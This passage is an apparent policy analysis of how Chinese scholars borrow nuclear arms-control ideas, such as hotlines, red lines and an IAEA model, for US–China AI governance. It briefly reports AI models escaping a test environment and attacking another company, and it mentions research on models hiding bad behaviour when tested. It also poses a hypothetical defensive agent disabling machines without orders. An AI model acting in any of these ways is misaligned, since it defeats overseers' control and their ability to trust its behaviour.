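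AI users are also spread across many countries. *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) reports that Chinese models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, rose from a small minority in February 2026 to a majority in September. In developing countries, their share was about two-thirds. OpenRouter's customers are developers, so these figures don't represent all AI use, but they show that a rule about using AI would have to reach many people outside the United States and China.

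However, Su and Jia underestimate how many countries shaped the nuclear system. Ireland proposed at the United Nations in 1958, ten years before the NPT opened for signature, measures against the spread of nuclear weapons. During the negotiations, countries without nuclear weapons pressed for the right to peaceful nuclear energy and a promise of disarmament.

The superpowers also could not make every country join the NPT. *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, an essay excerpted on the history site Bunk, lists China, France, Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa among the countries that stayed out at first. China and France did not join until 1992. The NPT's history is poor evidence that two powers can impose a rule on the world or get results quickly.

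The NPT has nevertheless outlasted much of what Washington and Moscow agreed between themselves. Two of the deals that Kissinger and Allison admired, the 1972 limits on missile defence and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range weapons, have collapsed. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. This record supports Su and Jia's preference for wide participation, though they don't cite it.

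Some AI agreements would need fewer participants. Most frontier models come from China and the United States, so the two governments could probably set a useful rule for training the most powerful models if they could make a handful of companies obey it. They would need far more help with a rule about what people do with models that anyone can download.

### Does cooperation need a crisis first?

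The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 helped push governments to control nuclear risks. AI had caused no comparable crisis when Su and Jia wrote in 2025. They think people who liken AI to nuclear weapons are using history as a warning in place of such a crisis. They worry that this warning will cause panic and draw attention away from AI's many civilian uses.

Zhu and colleagues also expect crises to come before rules. They write that new international norms usually follow a large and urgent crisis that alarms both leaders and the public, and that even then the norms take a fairly long time to develop. They compare autonomous weapons with landmines. Campaigners against mines had casualty figures and photographs of the injured, while campaigners against autonomous weapons have no clear evidence of a humanitarian disaster and so put less pressure on governments.

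The nuclear record fits this pattern only partly. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline and signed the partial test ban within a year of the Cuban crisis. But governments had founded the IAEA five years before the crisis, and in 1961 the UN General Assembly had called for an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. Hiroshima had already shown what the weapons could do. China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, was another shock on the way to the NPT, because it suggested that many more countries might soon have the bomb.

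Rules can also be useful before a crisis. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit before any government had stationed them there, and keeping them out was easier than removing them would have been. Governments may be slow to act on AI because there has been no crisis, but that is a poor reason to wait.

There has been a serious AI incident since Su and Jia wrote. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that many people called it a "warning shot", though the immediate harm was limited. By September, concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the Trump–Xi meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

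The two governments then announced their AI dialogue and incident channel about two months after OpenAI's disclosure, whereas the American–Soviet hotline took about eight months. But Yang describes the new channel as little more than an open line between the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, with no permanent technical staff. The summit produced no formal AI agreement. The title of an assessment by three specialists, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), suggests they thought the real shock was still to come.

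The July 2026 incident also differed from the Cuban crisis of 1962, when Kennedy and Khrushchev could each kill millions of people in the other's country. In July, one company's models attacked another company, which gave Washington a strong reason to supervise OpenAI but a weaker one to bargain with Beijing. The incident weakens Su and Jia's claim that AI has had no great crisis, but AI has still had nothing equivalent to the Cuban crisis.

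AI may never cause a single event that forces two leaders to negotiate. Li argues that the use of AI in recent wars, including the one in Ukraine, has already exposed many risks, among them deepfakes and automated attacks. Such harms could become very serious without that kind of event.

### The unequal bargain

Su and Jia fear that nuclear-style rules for AI would remind governments of the NPT's division between the five nuclear-weapon states and everyone else. A country that expected the rules to favour whoever was already ahead would have a reason to develop AI quickly, before the rules took effect. Su and Jia think this would waste resources and lead to an arms race.

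Suppose governments announced in 2027 that, from 2030, only countries that already had a model above a certain dangerous level could build more of them. The announcement would speed up the countries closest to that level. A country two years behind would have a strong reason to hurry, perhaps by skipping safety tests or copying a rival's model. A country ten years behind could not meet the deadline and might refuse to sign.

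The NPT avoided this problem by setting its cutoff for nuclear-weapon status eighteen months before it opened for signature, so no country could qualify by rushing to test a weapon. The cutoff caused lasting resentment, especially in India, which tested its first nuclear device in 1974 and has never joined.

A past cutoff date would work less well for AI. A treaty could reserve the most powerful training runs for countries that had already done them, but they would have to tighten the limit as algorithms improved, and each change would give latecomers another reason to hurry. Su and Jia's fear is therefore more convincing for AI than it would have been for nuclear weapons in 1968.

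Countries that are behind in AI would have less to fear from some proposals, such as the inspections OpenAI's leaders proposed for the most advanced developers, provided those countries could later cross the threshold for inspection on the same terms as everyone else.

China has been both an outsider to the NPT and a privileged member of it. Jiang recounts that Chinese leaders built a bomb to resist American and later Soviet threats, and denounced the treaty as a tool of superpower domination. By the 1980s they had come to see that proliferation could harm China's development and that staying outside the treaty was hurting its reputation. China eventually joined as a nuclear-weapon state. Its leaders had evidently decided that an unequal treaty could still serve their interests, which was easier for them than for countries that had to give up the right to nuclear weapons.

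Jiang also thinks the inequality is becoming harder to sustain. Developing countries increasingly want to shape international rules, and they complain that the nuclear powers neglect their promise to disarm. The article discusses AI only in terms of its effects on nuclear forces, and Jiang doesn't apply the criticism of the NPT to rules for AI.

Other Chinese writers object to unequal AI rules without mentioning the NPT. Zhu Rongsheng and Su Shi (2023), in *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向* ("Trends and new developments in global AI security governance"), accuse the United States, European countries and other developed states of using non-binding "soft rules" to strengthen their own position. Zhu (2023), in *Can Internet Governance Ensure Multilateralism?*, prefers rules that emerge from broad international participation.

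Chinese officials make a similar case. At the July 2023 Security Council debate where Guterres mentioned the IAEA as a possible model, Ambassador Zhang Jun called for a "non-discriminatory environment" and attacked "exclusive small clubs", according to the South China Morning Post's *China hits out at 'a certain country'*. In a 2025 statement on emerging technologies (*中国代表团在禁化武组织第110届执理会议题9"新兴技术"下所作发言*), China's delegation to the OPCW, which enforces the ban on chemical weapons, said that a few countries must not monopolise AI's development and governance.

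Chip controls hold China back, but its models are among the best in the world, so rules that divided countries by their current AI capabilities might put it in the privileged group, as the Nonproliferation Treaty did. Beijing would then have to choose between that privilege and its promise to speak for developing countries.

### Choosing the analogy for its politics

Su and Jia accept that some people sincerely believe the present resembles the Cold War. But they accuse American hawks of promoting the analogy to rally support at home for a tougher line on China.

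They give no names or examples here, though the accusation is plausible. Even if it is true, it doesn't show that the analogy is wrong, because a politician can repeat an accurate comparison for selfish reasons. The Chinese government wants access to American chips, so it also benefits when scholars argue that nuclear-style controls don't suit AI, but this doesn't make Su and Jia wrong either.

The accusation also conflates two analogies. Hawks who speak of a new Cold War usually mean that the United States must beat China, as it outlasted the Soviet Union. Kissinger and Allison used the same period to argue that the American and Chinese presidents should talk, and someone can accept that lesson while rejecting the hawks' one.

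Motives matter for predicting the political effects of the nuclear comparison. An official may bring up the nuclear age to justify talks with Beijing, but voters who remember it mainly as an arms race may ask why their government is talking to the other side at all.

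## Which parts of nuclear practice do Chinese scholars want to borrow?

Several Chinese scholars who don't propose an AI version of the IAEA still want to borrow from nuclear practice. Most often they choose tools that helped nuclear rivals avoid accidental war, such as the hotline between Washington and Moscow. Some also adapt ideas from the nonproliferation regime, usually in a much looser form.

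### The 1963 hotline and time to verify

Dong Ting of Tsinghua recounts the history of the Washington-Moscow hotline in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the English version of the June 2026 CISS collection. During the Cuban missile crisis, cables between the two capitals often took several hours to arrive, and the Americans needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one critical message from Khrushchev to Kennedy. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, which at first carried written messages by teletype rather than phone calls.

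By Dong's account, leaders first used the link formally during the Six-Day War of 1967, and used it again during wars in 1971 and 1973. More than once it gave them a few more hours before they had to make an irreversible decision, though it settled none of the basic disputes of the Cold War.

Dong wants the same breathing space for responding to AI-generated disinformation. A fake video of American sailors firing on a Chinese fishing boat, for example, could spread within hours, and because the two governments distrust each other, officials might assume the worst before anyone had checked it. Dong would add an arrangement to existing crisis channels that gives the two sides a few hours to consult before either responds politically.

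The comparison is loose because Kennedy and Khrushchev lacked a fast connection in 1962, whereas today's leaders can talk within minutes but may not know whether a video is real. Dong notes that someone can make a convincing fake in minutes, while professional forensic work takes days or weeks. A pause of a few hours would usually end before the experts had finished. The US Navy could use that time to check where its ships had been, but this would help only if Beijing believed the answer.

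Dong also proposes that the two countries make their technical labels for AI-generated content compatible. That might help here, because either country could see where a video came from and whether anyone had altered it. The labels would work best for material made with cooperative companies' tools, since a determined forger could remove the label or never add one.

### A channel that only clarifies

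Qi Haotian of Peking University also cites the American–Soviet hotline, but would use an AI version for military incidents. Officials would use it only to find out whether a dangerous AI-related anomaly was "real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading", not to resolve a crisis or settle blame.

Qi suggests a minimum template for the information the two sides would exchange. They might use it, for example, if an AI agent defending an American naval network traced an intrusion to a Chinese data centre and started disabling machines there without orders.

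| Item in Qi's template | What the first American message might report |
|---|---|
| Time window | The activity began at 02:10 GMT and may be continuing |
| Affected sector | A commercial data centre; no known effect on military systems |
| Preliminary confidence in attribution | High confidence that American software is responsible |
| Signs of spoofing | None so far |
| Steps to contain the spread | Operators have cut the agent's network access |

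A 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow is a closer precedent for this than the hotline. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. Such incidents are rare and obviously serious, but AI systems misbehave all the time, so governments would have to decide which anomalies to report. If they reported too many, officials would learn to ignore the channel.

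The item on spoofing could be particularly useful. Lu Chuanying warns in the March 2026 CISS report that non-state groups could stage "false-flag" operations, because nobody can reliably trace an AI model's output to its source. A government investigating alone might blame its rival for an attack that a criminal gang had designed to look official. Two governments that shared their findings would be more likely to discover that neither was responsible.

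### Would anyone answer?

In September 2026, about two weeks before Xi visited Washington, Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan proposed a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. Jiang and Melanie Sisson of Brookings had both taken part in the Brookings–CISS dialogue, and AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports their proposals. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presents an American and a Chinese view.

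Jiang worries that one country's defensive AI might respond to suspicious activity in cyberspace, and that the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before it understood what had happened. Over a hotline, a government could explain that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Jiang also warns that automated exchanges could escalate too quickly for humans to intervene. The hotline therefore probably wouldn't stop the first few rounds, but it might stop leaders from ordering something worse afterwards.

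Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University questions the value of the existing US–China military hotline because Chinese officials refused American calls about the "spy balloon" in February 2023. She also argues that junior Chinese officers can't take the initiative, and that nobody in the system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have agreed on a response, "which may take days if not longer".

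Qi's narrower design answers part of this objection. Leaders may find it easier to approve a message that assigns no blame, and they could authorise the template in advance so that duty officers could send it without asking. But Qi doesn't spell out this permission, and without it the message might wait for approval like any other. The template also isn't entirely neutral, because stating confidence in attribution comes close to assigning blame. Naming the affected sector may also reveal to a rival where an attack succeeded.

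A template won't help if a government has decided not to talk. But Chinese leaders would have a stronger reason to answer during an AI incident than they had over the balloon, because silence might lead to retaliation for something nobody had ordered. Regular use would also help. Operators of the Moscow–Washington link exchanged test messages every hour, which kept the equipment working and the staff in practice.

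AsiaOne notes that AI is a formal responsibility of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's Department of Arms Control, while several American agencies share the subject. This is a problem for Washington because a Chinese duty officer would need to know which American agency to call.

The US and Chinese governments are now building a channel, though not necessarily the one that these scholars want. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported on 21 September that the two governments would use the proposed channel to notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official announcements from a few days later. The American one refers to "SI incidents" and the Chinese one to "AI incidents", because President Trump prefers the term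 "super intelligence" to AI. Neither quoted passage defines an incident.

As of 12 November, the channel was still being developed, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*. It would cover serious incidents involving each country's models. The Treasury secretary and a Chinese vice-premier led the talks, so Jiang's proposed hotline between the two militaries would be a separate step.

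In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests that the governments start with "selective sharing" of limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public. Officials could use a public case to practise filling in something like Qi's template before they have to do it in a crisis.

### Red lines around nuclear command

Jiang also wants the two countries to agree on explicit red lines. These would bar AI from deciding independently to use nuclear weapons and from attacking nuclear command systems autonomously, and would protect critical infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare. Sisson similarly proposes that only humans be allowed to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications, or on its strategically important infrastructure.

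The superpowers accepted a comparable rule in their 1972 agreements, promising not to interfere with the satellites and other technical means each used to check the other's compliance. This made both sides safer, because a government that suddenly lost its ability to monitor its rival might fear an attack. Nuclear command systems need protection for much the same reason.

The proposed AI rule would be harder to apply because it depends on whether a human or an AI ordered the attack. As AsiaOne describes them, the proposals restrict attacks that AI starts by itself, so a human commander could apparently still order the same attack. The victim would see the same damage either way. A ban on all cyberattacks against nuclear command would be simpler to judge, but the two militaries may not want to give up such attacks.

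The red lines might also discourage the two governments from reporting accidents honestly over the hotline. If an American AI system attacked a Chinese nuclear network without orders, reporting it would mean admitting that the United States had broken its promise. The governments could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance to treat a promptly reported accident differently from a deliberate breach.

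Xiao Qian takes a similar view of red lines in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, which calls for the two countries to define and mutually recognise them. Xiao would start with a technical discussion and welcomes Sisson's suggestion that experts rank the risks. Ranking them seems sensible, since a long list of forbidden acts would be harder to negotiate and might make the most important ones look ordinary.

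### Extending the promise of human control

Jiang's first red line builds on the understanding that Xi and President Biden reached in November 2024. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, date it to 16 November, at a meeting in Lima; Qi's essay mistakenly puts it in December. The two leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the wording that Lonergan (2026) quotes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*

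An analysis from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, points out that the understanding covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not AI elsewhere in the command system. A government could still let AI track missiles, judge whether an attack had begun and recommend a response, as long as a person made the final choice. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cited by AsiaOne, considers the understanding important but sees signs that both countries are putting more AI into nuclear and related systems.

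Even the final choice can involve very different amounts of human control. One officer may study the evidence for ten minutes before choosing a target. Another may have ten seconds to approve a target that a computer has chosen, and a third may only be able to cancel an attack already under way. A government could claim in all three cases that a human was in control.

Jiang therefore wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same words for different levels of autonomy. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) reported that the unofficial dialogue had not produced an agreed glossary. Chinese participants had begun to explain what they meant by the phrase, but it was missing from the American terminology. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons instead calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". Jiang's policy brief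 *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* calls for more research on actual military systems to establish what meaningful control means in practice.

Sun Chenghao would extend the 2024 understanding to more countries and more weapons. Sun proposes that China and the United States take it to the United Nations and encourage Britain, France and Russia to adopt it. Russia would be the most valuable addition, because Britain and France already made a similar commitment alongside the United States in 2022. In the Chinese text of the essay, Sun hopes the understanding will gradually become a more binding multilateral rule, but the English version leaves out "binding".

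Extending the promise to more weapons would be harder. The English version of Sun's essay mentions "other strategic systems with high deterrence potential", while the Chinese version specifies conventional strategic weapons with deterrent power and enormous destructive force. Long-range conventional missiles might qualify. Leaders give up very little by making the promise for nuclear weapons, because few would want a machine to make that decision anyway. Armed forces may value AI's speed much more when firing conventional missiles, and the promise would require them to give up some of that speed. Sun accepts that the definition and scope need further work, and suggests starting in track-two talks.

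Sun also wants the two sides to break nuclear systems and possible conflicts into steps of deployment and decision, then look for the risks in each. This could address the gap that RSIS identifies. Experts might decide, for example, that AI can help plan maintenance but shouldn't be the only source of warning of incoming missiles.

### Nonproliferation of uses

Zheng Lefeng keeps the word "nonproliferation" but changes what it means. After explaining why controls on materials wouldn't work for AI, Zheng argues that nonproliferation in the AI age should aim to prevent the most dangerous uses through multilateral cooperation, rather than control technology in the traditional sense. The Chinese text puts the word in quotation marks, which suggests Zheng knows the meaning has shifted.

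The NPT forbids most countries from having nuclear weapons, whatever they plan to do with them. Zheng's approach would not treat having a powerful AI model as the problem. Beijing and Washington would restart government talks, look for minimal agreement on issues such as model safety and biological and cyber risks, and develop a list of red lines. They would then win wider support for the list and connect it with the UN's work against terrorism. No country would have to accept a permanently inferior status like the one non-nuclear states accepted in 1968.

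American officials have used "proliferation" in a more traditional way. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, described the planned government talks as "aimed at halting proliferation of powerful AI models … to non-state actors", according to the newsletter aisafetychina. If a Chinese company released a very powerful open-weight model, it would immediately defeat Bessent's aim. Under Zheng's definition, the release might be acceptable unless it made one of the most dangerous uses much more likely.

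The disadvantage of Zheng's approach is that it leaves less time to act. A group that wants a nuclear weapon has to find fissile material first, but a group with a capable model may be only hours away from a cyberattack.

A list of forbidden uses also wouldn't do much by itself, since nearly every country already bans terrorism and attacks on hospitals. The list would be more useful if it specified what governments should require of the companies and laboratories that might notice an attack being prepared. Zheng's insistence on state responsibility suggests a similar approach.

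### Sharing information about misuse

Liao Fan, who directs the Institute of World Economics and Politics at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, made a related suggestion in the state-run *Guangming Daily* in September 2026. According to ChinaTechNews' English-language summary, *Treat AI Like Nukes* (2026), Liao suggests that countries explore cooperative mechanisms, inspired by nuclear nonproliferation, to monitor AI misuse and share information about it. The summary's headline, in which Beijing "demands" UN controls, is much stronger than the suggestion described in its text.

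The suggestion applies to only some of the risks Liao discusses. It is aimed at criminals and terrorists who use open-source models or commercial services to carry out cyberattacks, make deepfakes or produce dangerous materials. Liao puts hallucinations, biased algorithms and software flaws in a separate category.

Liao takes very little from the restrictive side of nonproliferation. He or she criticises exclusive technology blocs and urges regulators not to define national security so broadly that it limits other countries' right to develop. The closest nuclear model for what Liao wants is probably the IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database, set up in 1995. Governments voluntarily report nuclear and other radioactive material that is missing or has been found in unauthorised possession, so that other governments can watch for it.

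In an AI version, Brazilian police might find that a gang had used a modified open model to break into hospital computers. Brazil would report the model, the method and the warning signs, and other countries would check whether their hospitals had the same weakness.

China is already developing some of the necessary procedures. In the CISS report, Li Qiang describes the Chinese AI industry's efforts to standardise how organisations describe and exchange information about security threats. China's internet regulator also issued rules in 2025 for grading and reporting cybersecurity incidents.

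An international system would need a higher reporting threshold than the nuclear database. A missing container of radioactive material is a distinct event, but people use AI for fraud every day, and reporting every case would make the important ones hard to find. Governments may also withhold the most useful information. Sun observes that the great powers have plenty of intelligence and AI tools for counterterrorism but avoid sharing them for fear of leaks. Lu adds that non-state groups could use AI to analyse public information about safeguards and evade them. The most sensitive reports would therefore have to stay confidential, which might exclude many of the developing countries that Liao wants to include.

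### Why arms control is easier to borrow

The table separates proposals about how the two rivals treat each other from proposals to stop others from getting or misusing the technology. It includes Sun's export controls and Xiao's graded releases.

| Scholar | Closer to arms control | Closer to nonproliferation |
|---|---|---|
| Dong Ting | Time to consult over AI disinformation | |
| Qi Haotian | Anomaly channel, codes of conduct | |
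| Jiang Tianjiao | Military hotline, red lines | |
| Xiao Qian | Incident communication, red lines | Limits on releasing the most dangerous models |
| Sun Chenghao | Wider promise of human control | Export controls, checks on cloud customers |
| Zheng Lefeng | Government talks, shared red lines | Preventing the most dangerous uses |
| Liao Fan | Red lines, open communication | Monitoring and reporting misuse |

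All seven want to borrow from the first column, and four also want to borrow from the second. Sun's export controls are the closest of the nonproliferation proposals to existing nuclear practice. Not every entry is a deliberate borrowing. Dong and Qi cite the American–Soviet hotline, and Zheng and Liao refer to nonproliferation, but Xiao presents graded releases without claiming a nuclear model.

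The sample is also small and far from random. Everyone except Liao has written for CISS or taken part in its dialogue with Brookings, and people who have spent years in bilateral talks are likely to propose bilateral measures.

Lonergan prefers to call the September 2026 dialogue and incident channel "confidence-building measures" rather than arms control, meaning voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and make them more transparent to each other. The dialogue and channel don't restrain either country's AI or change the balance between the two countries, and they include no verification or enforcement. Schelling and Halperin used "arms control" more broadly, for cooperation that made war less likely, and a hotline fits that meaning.

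The modest scope of such tools helps explain why they are popular. A hotline doesn't require inspectors or a count of chips, and neither government has to slow its AI development. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, told a Brookings audience that arms control was not a suitable framework for AI at this stage. He cited different perceptions of risk and a lack of data for negotiations, according to China Daily. Both would be serious obstacles to a treaty limiting AI, but much less serious for a hotline agreement.

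A hotline also doesn't depend on AI being similar to nuclear technology. It is useful when something alarming happens, nobody knows who is responsible, and a frightened government might act before it finds out. An AI incident could create that situation even though software has little in common with plutonium. Su and Jia's warning about the "Cold War error" also applies less to a hotline, because two governments can install a line between their capitals without assuming that they run the world. They would, however, need other countries' agreement to make Sun's or Zheng's rules global.

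Nonproliferation is also politically awkward for Chinese scholars because keeping dangerous technology from others can look much like the American chip controls that Beijing opposes. China argues that AI safety must not become a pretext for technological barriers. Zheng and Liao can recommend a form of nonproliferation without contradicting that position because they focus on misuse and leave access to the technology largely open.

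## Do Chinese scholars think an IAEA for AI would work, and what would they build instead?

Few Chinese scholars have said directly whether an IAEA for AI would work. Su and Jia have, and they reject the idea. Others describe the international arrangements they want without mentioning the agency, so their plans have to be compared with the IAEA one function at a time.

### Who has given a verdict?

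In January 2026 the *People's Daily* ran *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is watching superintelligent AI"), an interview with Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Four months later Jiang Tianjiao and Jiang Junji (2026) of Fudan University published *以联合国为"主渠道"的全球人工智能治理进程* ("Global AI governance with the UN as its 'main channel'"). The table compares these two texts with Su and Jia's article and three essays from CISS's March 2026 report on non-state actors.

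| Scholar | Institution | Text | Date | Would an IAEA for AI work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and Jia | Shanghai Jiao Tong University | Article on the nuclear comparison | 2025 | Misconceived |
| Zeng Yi | Chinese Academy of Sciences | *People's Daily* interview | January 2026 | Does not say |
| Lu Chuanying | Tongji University | CISS essay | March 2026 | Does not say |
| Qi Haotian | Peking University | CISS essay | March 2026 | Does not say |
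| Zheng Lefeng | Tsinghua University | CISS essay | March 2026 | Does not say, but finds the wider nonproliferation regime partly useful |
| Jiang and Jiang | Fudan University | Journal article on the UN | May 2026 | Does not say |

Nobody in the table calls an IAEA for AI workable, but their silence is weak evidence of opposition. The CISS contributors had little reason to mention the idea, because they were writing about terrorists and criminals, and the IAEA inspects governments.

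The sources cited here don't show whether CICIR or Xue Lan, the dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, supports or opposes an IAEA for AI. Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese policy, introduces Xue's July 2026 interview with the *People's Daily* as a discussion of AI's risks and China's responsibility in governing the technology. Someone could agree with Xue on both and still support or oppose such an agency. A survey by CICIR's Li Yan for the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance covers the present state of AI governance, its paradoxes and its possible future, which is a much wider subject than the nuclear comparison. One researcher's survey also doesn't establish the institute's position.

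### What Zeng Yi asked for

Zeng comes closest to wanting the kind of body that OpenAI's leaders proposed. In the interview, Zeng said the world needs an efficient international institution that is able to act, so that it can coordinate AI governance and keep AI safe. The Chinese word for this ability to act, *zhixingli* (执行力), can mean competence in carrying out decisions or something closer to the power to enforce them. Zeng didn't mention inspectors or penalties, and an institution that coordinates governments could be much weaker than one that checks on them.

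Like OpenAI's leaders, Zeng was talking about superintelligence, meaning systems that surpass people in every respect. Zeng thinks such a system might become conscious and form its own aims, and that a small mismatch between those aims and human values could end in disaster once the system was powerful enough. One country might build the first superintelligence by itself, but making it safe for everybody would take international cooperation, and Zeng would accept slower progress in return.

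Earlier in the interview, Zeng was asked why people wouldn't eventually learn to manage superintelligence, as they usually do with new technologies. Zeng began the answer, which included the warning about mismatched values, by saying that nobody can simply compare superintelligence to any technological tool in history. Zeng was arguing against complacency and didn't mention nuclear power or weapons. Still, someone who believes this has little reason to use the IAEA as a template, and Zeng's call for a strong institution shouldn't be read as an endorsement of an IAEA for AI.

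Zeng pointed to the UN's new scientific panel and global dialogue on AI as a start, and said this work should go further. The panel assesses evidence and the dialogue brings governments together. Neither can order a company to stop, so both fall far short of the institution Zeng wants.

Zeng also mentioned research in which AI models hid their bad behaviour when they recognised a test. This would be a serious problem for an AI inspector, whereas uranium's enrichment level stays the same when an inspector measures it.

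### The IAEA's jobs, taken separately

The IAEA sets safety standards, helps countries use nuclear technology, inspects them, and reports those that break the rules. Chinese scholars are much keener on the first two jobs than on the last two.

Nearly all of these scholars want some common standards. Lu would make minimum standards legally binding. Qi suggests that China and the United States begin by adopting the same basic safeguards, such as blocking dangerous answers about chemistry and biology. Even Su and Jia praise risk grading, audits and "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies try out a product under a regulator's supervision, but they object to giving one central authority these tools.

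Support for sharing the benefits of AI is broader still. In the Fudan report *全球人工智能治理趋势* ("Trends in global AI governance"), Yao Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that rich countries should help poorer ones build their own abilities, because selling them equipment or running short courses would leave them dependent. This help would include local computing power, training, tools for testing safety, and models for neglected languages. They write that only about 1,500 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have enough digital material to train a model. Lu would add a shared pool of safety technology, to which countries would contribute voluntarily.

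The IAEA requires the projects it assists to accept safeguards. Chinese scholars generally propose that an AI agency offer help without a similar condition. This makes their proposals more attractive to developing countries, but it gives up one of the few peaceful ways an agency can persuade a government to accept inspections. With such a condition, an AI agency could, for example, offer computing time to a university in Ghana if the university lets outside experts test whatever it trains with that time.

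Lu, Qi and Liao Fan all want countries to share information about dangers and misuse. Reporting a government for breaking a promise is more contentious. Among the scholars in the table, only Lu proposes a system for making countries comply with an agreement, and Lu doesn't say who would judge a breach.

International inspection has the least support. Lu again comes closest, proposing that countries test frontier models together and recognise one another's evaluation standards. Joint testing would help governments agree on how dangerous a model is, but it would happen only by invitation, so a government with something to hide could avoid it.

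### The case against a single authority

Su and Jia's main institutional objection is that AI already has a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge of the rest. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, predicted the same outcome, rather than "a single, tidy, institutional solution", in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). For example, a company that sells a diagnostic AI tool in several countries has to satisfy the European Union's AI law and each country's medical regulator, and it may also follow technical standards from one international body and ethical guidance from another.

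Su and Jia give two reasons for thinking this arrangement will last. First, the European Union, the United States, Britain and China are developing very different systems of regulation, and Su and Jia see little reason to expect the differences to shrink. Second, they think regulators have already produced a much richer set of tools and ideas for AI than the single logic of nuclear control allows. An authority modeled on nuclear control would have to override those differences and discard many of those tools and ideas.

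They credit the description to a 2018 article by Lu and the American researcher John Mallery, *体制复合体理论视角下的人工智能全球治理进程* ("The global governance of AI from the perspective of regime-complex theory"). It appeared five years before OpenAI's leaders proposed their agency, so it wasn't a response to their proposal. Other Chinese scholars have since taken up the idea. Gui Changni's *人工智能全球治理机制复合体构建探析* ("On building a regime complex for global AI governance") appeared in the journal *战略决策研究* in 2024, and its title presents such a complex as something to build deliberately.

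National differences alone don't rule out a common inspectorate. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023 while South Korea was building more, and both accept IAEA safeguards. Members can disagree about nuclear energy as long as they agree not to secretly divert material to weapons. Countries with very different rules on privacy or copyright could likewise accept a shared check on whether a model helps people make a pathogen.

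Nuclear governance is also less unified than Su and Jia suggest. The IAEA works alongside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the European inspectorate Euratom, regional treaties that ban nuclear weapons, and an organisation in Vienna that runs a worldwide network of stations to detect nuclear tests. By most definitions, this is a regime complex too. An IAEA for AI could be one institution among many, roughly as the IAEA is.

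Su and Jia could reply that the nuclear institutions share an aim, whereas AI regulators worry about problems ranging from biased hiring software to autonomous weapons. This is a better argument, but it depends on their belief that nobody can say in advance what AI's dangers are. If governments can name a danger, it matters much less that their other rules vary.

Yao and colleagues want countries to agree on which AI risks are intolerable, including the loss of control over highly autonomous systems, misjudgements by autonomous weapons, and AI attacks on power grids, financial systems and satellites. On other issues, such as jobs and privacy, they would let countries set their own rules. They consider a uniform global framework with high standards unrealistic in the near future and advise governments to lower their expectations. They differ from Su and Jia mainly in thinking that a few common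 prohibitions can coexist with otherwise different national rules.

They are also more worried about the patchwork's drawbacks. They cite a forecast by the research company IDC that by 2028 differences between national laws will force about 70 per cent of multinational companies to run separate AI systems in different jurisdictions. Companies could also train their models where the rules are loose and process users' data where privacy protection is weak, and governments might then relax their own rules to compete. A central authority could prevent some of this. Su and Jia treat variety as a strength, but they too hope that talks among all those involved will eventually turn today's experiments into a global mechanism based on consensus.

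### The United Nations as "main channel"

Chinese officials call the UN the main channel for governing AI, and Jiang and Jiang try to explain what that means. In their account, the UN would be a hub within the regime complex. It would connect the many existing bodies, bring their rules closer together and make sure that poorer countries take part. It wouldn't have exclusive control, and the other bodies would have to cooperate willingly. This arrangement would copy the IAEA's nearly universal membership and technical help, but not its inspectors.

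The UN does run many AI projects. Its July 2025 survey covered 53 UN bodies and 729 AI projects, 79 per cent more projects than a year earlier. Jiang and Jiang also show that voluntary guidance can have some effect. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture organisation, published a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021 and a method for judging how ready a country is to use AI. Nearly a hundred countries have completed such an assessment, started one or plan to. Colombia's Constitutional Court cited the recommendation when it ruled on judges' use of generative AI.

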